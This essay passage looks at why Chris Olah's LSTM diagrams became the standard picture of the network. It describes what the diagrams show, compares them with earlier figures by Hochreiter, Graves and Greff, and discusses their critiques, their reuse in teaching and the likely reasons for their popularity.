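By 2025 LSTMs were no longer central to the field. Hashimoto describes Transformers as dominant for all tasks. *Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), another Stanford lecture, introduces RNNs and their variants as simple models that were common before Transformers. In Mueller's 2026 course, students must build a plain RNN for homework and can build an LSTM for extra credit.

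LSTMs still have some practical uses. Batra recommends recurrent networks for streaming, where input arrives one item at a time, and for tiny devices such as always-on sensors with a few kilobytes of memory. An LSTM's state size and the work needed for each new item stay constant as the sequence grows, while a standard Transformer has to look back over an ever-longer history.

This advantage has also brought recurrence back in a new form. RWKV and Mamba, both from 2023, carry a fixed-size state from step to step when they run, as an LSTM does, but they can process the steps of a sequence in parallel during training. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which Hashimoto labels "RNN++". Batra says in his lecture that these newer designs match the quality of Transformers, and calls them a "quiet comeback". The essay doesn't cover them, but readers who understand its cell state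 already know what it means to carry a memory forward and update it at each step.

Most people who open the essay today are probably students, not engineers about to build an LSTM. Batra teaches recurrent networks before Transformers because the weaknesses of recurrent networks motivate attention, and the essay follows the same order. It also introduces an idea that outlived the LSTM. Hashimoto marks the point on Olah's diagram where new content is added to the cell state and writes, "The + sign is the secret!" He then connects this addition to residual connections, which Transformers use throughout. These add a layer's input to its output, giving information and gradients a direct path through a very deep network.

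## Why did its diagrams become the usual picture of an LSTM?

Hashimoto could write labels directly on Olah's diagram because it has plenty of empty space and only a few kinds of symbol. The diagram is also simple enough to redraw from a description in words.

### What the diagram contains

"Understanding LSTM Networks" depicts an LSTM as the same box repeated three times in a row, once for each step of the sequence. An input x enters each box from below, and a hidden state h leaves at the top. The two outer boxes contain only the letter A, while the middle one shows its contents. The cell state runs through it from left to right along the top and the hidden state along the bottom, and both lines continue into the next box.

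Inside the open box, x joins the previous hidden state, and the combined line branches up into four yellow boxes. From left to right, these are the forget gate (σ), the input gate (σ), the layer for the candidate values (tanh) and the output gate (σ). The forget gate's output goes up to a pink multiplication circle on the cell-state line. The input gate's output and the candidate values meet at another multiplication circle, and their product goes up to a pink plus sign further along the cell-state line. Past the plus sign, the line forks. One branch continues to the next box, and the other comes down through a pink tanh to a last multiplication circle, where the output gate scales it to produce the new hidden state.

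*Understanding LSTM Networks* explains the notation in three sentences. Each line carries a whole vector, yellow boxes are learned layers, and pink circles are pointwise operations, which work on each component separately. Lines that merge join their vectors end to end, and a line that forks sends copies to different places. The colours matter most for tanh, which appears once in yellow as a layer with its own weights and once in pink as an operation that only squashes its inputs.

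Olah draws the plain RNN in the same style, with a single yellow box in the middle module, so readers can compare the two networks part by part. The walk-through then repeats the LSTM module in the same layout four times, once for each stage, with the active part highlighted and the rest faded, next to the one or two equations for that stage. At the forget stage, for example, only the leftmost yellow box and its connections are highlighted, beside the equation for f. By the last picture, the reader has seen all six equations and where each one belongs in the diagram.

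### How earlier figures drew it

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a single memory cell as a box with its two gates outside. A loop labelled 1.0 returns the stored value to the cell one step later. The other labels are symbols such as net, g, h and s, so a reader must already know that net is a weighted sum of inputs, g and h are squashing functions, and s is the stored value. The caption refers to the text and an appendix for details.

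Drawings of this kind were still appearing in 2011, when *Biologically inspired emotion recognition from speech* included one. Its caption describes three dark-grey nodes for the gates, small white nodes for multiplication and the "constant error carousel" in the centre. A reader has to know why training needs a constant error to understand that centre.

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, split the explanation between two figures. The first shows a whole network with several layers, unrolled over time, and the second shows the inside of one cell. The second is captioned only "Long Short-term Memory Cell" and is followed by five equations. Three of them include terms for peephole connections, which a beginner doesn't need. Readers have to work out for themselves how the cell fits into the unrolled network.

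Greff and colleagues put a simple recurrent unit next to an LSTM block, much as Olah did a few months later. Their block includes peepholes, in blue, and its output loops back to the block input and all three gates. Showing every connection suits a paper that removes or changes them one at a time, but a newcomer has to work out which lines carry values from the current step and which from the previous one. Jozefowicz and colleagues, also in 2015, used the caption of their LSTM figure to explain the cell in terms of i, j, c, h and f, which mainly helps readers who know the equations.

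Olah's diagram shows time without loops, with the past on the left, the future on the right, and the memory as a line connecting them. It also shows the inside of a cell within the chain, so the reader doesn't have to combine two figures. These choices suit the essay well because readers have already learned from it how to unroll a loop.

### What the diagram leaves out

In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) argues that informal diagrams like Olah's omit information people need to build a network. The main example is the paper that introduced the Transformer, whose figures don't give the sizes of the data or show which dimension the softmax function works along. Adding labels wouldn't solve this, in Abbott's view, because the drawings have no place for the missing information. Abbott blames the "curse of knowledge", which makes it hard for authors who understand a design to notice what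 a newcomer can't see.

Abbott also cites a 2019 study in which Raff could reproduce only 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code. The study tested whole papers, so it gives little indication of how much the diagrams were to blame. Papers with more equations were harder to reproduce, which suggests that replacing drawings with mathematics wouldn't be enough.

Olah's diagram has some of the same gaps. It doesn't show how many numbers each line carries. In an LSTM with 100 numbers in its hidden state and 50 in each input, for example, the merged line carries 150 numbers and each yellow box turns them into 100. The weights and biases appear only as symbols in the equations beside the step pictures.

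Olah's diagrams omit the sizes of the vectors, but this matters less than it does in the Transformer figures. Pointwise operations need vectors of equal length, so if one vector entering a pink circle has 100 numbers, the others must too. When two lines merge, the lengths of their vectors add. A programmer who has chosen the sizes of the input and the hidden state can therefore work out the rest. A Transformer works on tables of numbers, with a row for each word, so a reader of its diagram also needs to know whether an operation runs along the rows or down the columns.

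A beginner is more likely to be confused about which weights are shared. The three σ boxes inside a module have different weights even though they look identical, and the three modules in the chain are one network with one set of weights, drawn three times. Olah explains that the modules are copies, and the subscripts in the equations distinguish the gates, but someone who sees only the picture on a slide doesn't have the explanation or the equations.

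Abbott's alternative is a stricter graphical language that tracks the shape of the data throughout. It wouldn't yet replace Olah's diagram, because the 2024 paper doesn't cover recursive models.

Before writing the essay, Olah practised explaining LSTMs in two seminar series he taught, which gave him at least some protection against the curse of knowledge. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the participants for their patience and feedback. He also thanks several people for comments on the visualizations, and especially Kyunghyun Cho, who led the work on the GRU, for "extremely thoughtful correspondence about my diagrams". He doesn't say what changed as a result. Olah later spoke of combining machine learning with drawing, and the essay benefits from that combination because he both chose the order of the explanation and drew the pictures for it.

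### Copies, redrawings and rivals

Less than eight months after the essay appeared, *Visualizations of RNN units* (Kvita, 2016) presented new versions of three of its diagrams: the unrolled RNN, the LSTM and the GRU. Kvita was writing a thesis and found that Olah's image files didn't look professional in a PDF, so the new versions were vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. Kvita credited Olah as the inspiration, added peepholes that others could easily remove, and invited readers to reuse the files.

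On the second of the two Stanford slides, Hashimoto adapted the diagram differently, adding names for the vectors and short notes at each operation, such as "Forget some cell content". These labels give students part of the essay's walk-through in the diagram itself.

A Packt textbook on the programming library Keras describes an LSTM diagram much as Olah describes his. Each line carries an entire vector, splitting a line copies its value, boxes are learned layers, and circles are pointwise operations. The memory enters at the top left and the previous activations at the bottom left, as in Olah's drawing. The passage doesn't mention Olah, so the link is an inference, but so many matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence.

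The essay gives no terms for reusing its images. The journal *Distill*, which Olah helped found, allows anyone to reuse its own diagrams with attribution under a Creative Commons licence. That licence doesn't seem to cover the LSTM diagrams, because *Distill*'s FAQ lists Olah's blog as a separate resource. Giving credit, as Kvita and Hashimoto did, is good practice but doesn't replace a licence.

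Other pictures of the LSTM also stayed in use. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) takes its LSTM figure from a 2015 paper by Xu and colleagues, and *A Survey of Natural Language Generation Techniques* (2019) credits its figure to a 2015 paper by Lipton and colleagues. Van Houdt's master's thesis *Deep Learning* (2019), which reviews the LSTM, uses a block with peepholes and a legend, much closer to the figure by Greff and colleagues than to Olah's.

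The evidence that Olah's picture is the usual one therefore consists of examples, not a count of LSTM figures. Most examples of reuse come from teaching, and the exceptions come from academic writing. That may be a real difference, since lecturers need a picture that beginners can follow while researchers may want one that shows every connection, but half a dozen cases are too few to establish it.

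### Which causes mattered?

Early timing alone can't explain the diagram's success, because competing papers were also available when demand for explanations of LSTMs began to grow rapidly. Greff and colleagues released their paper in March 2015. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, which tried to reconcile the field's conflicting notation and names, followed in June. Olah's essay came out in late August.

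Olah's essay was more widely distributed than its rivals, mainly through the link in Google's TensorFlow tutorial. Many programmers would have seen its diagram first, whether or not it was better than the others, and those who later had to explain an LSTM could reuse the picture they had learned from.

The diagrams were also easy to copy. Anyone could save an image from the blog, and the basic shapes made it quick to redraw. The 2016 version of the paper by Greff and colleagues has a notice requiring permission from its publisher, IEEE, to reuse any copyrighted part in other works. Olah's post had no notice, so it probably deterred fewer people, although the lack of a notice doesn't grant permission.

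The lack of a strong convention for drawing neural networks may have helped too. Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020), in *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, examined 120 diagrams from recent conference papers and found few shared conventions. They then interviewed 12 researchers and data scientists, ten of whom commented on the lack of a standard visual language. Three said they modelled their own figures on those in papers they cited. If that habit is common, it would help diagrams that became popular early to stay popular.

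The study didn't examine Olah's figures, and Marshall and colleagues warn that such a small set of interviews can't support general conclusions. It also looked at diagrams of whole systems rather than a single cell. A loose tradition of drawing the LSTM cell as gates around a central memory had existed since 1997, so Olah's diagram can't have succeeded simply because there were no others.

This makes clarity a more plausible cause, although the interviews also show that clarity is hard to measure. Participants rarely agreed on which diagrams they liked. Their agreement score was 0.094, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Ten people liked the most popular example, and two liked the least popular.

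The participants agreed more about what they needed. Nine wanted a diagram to give an overview, and eight wanted several diagrams, usually an overview followed by one or more for the details. All 12 valued consistency within a diagram, and unexplained symbols often frustrated nine of them. Olah's essay does well on each of these points, with one overview, a key to its symbols and a set of close-ups in the same style. The participants disagreed about whether a row of four circles meant a vector with exactly four numbers. Olah avoids this problem by drawing every vector as a single line, whatever its length.

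The diagram's clarity and wide distribution probably reinforced each other. Google's links gave it a large audience, but they don't explain why Hashimoto still chose it nearly ten years later, when there were many alternatives. Familiarity might explain that choice just as well as clarity. To test clarity without familiarity, researchers could give each of the 2015 drawings to a different group of people who had never seen an LSTM and ask them to work through one step by hand.
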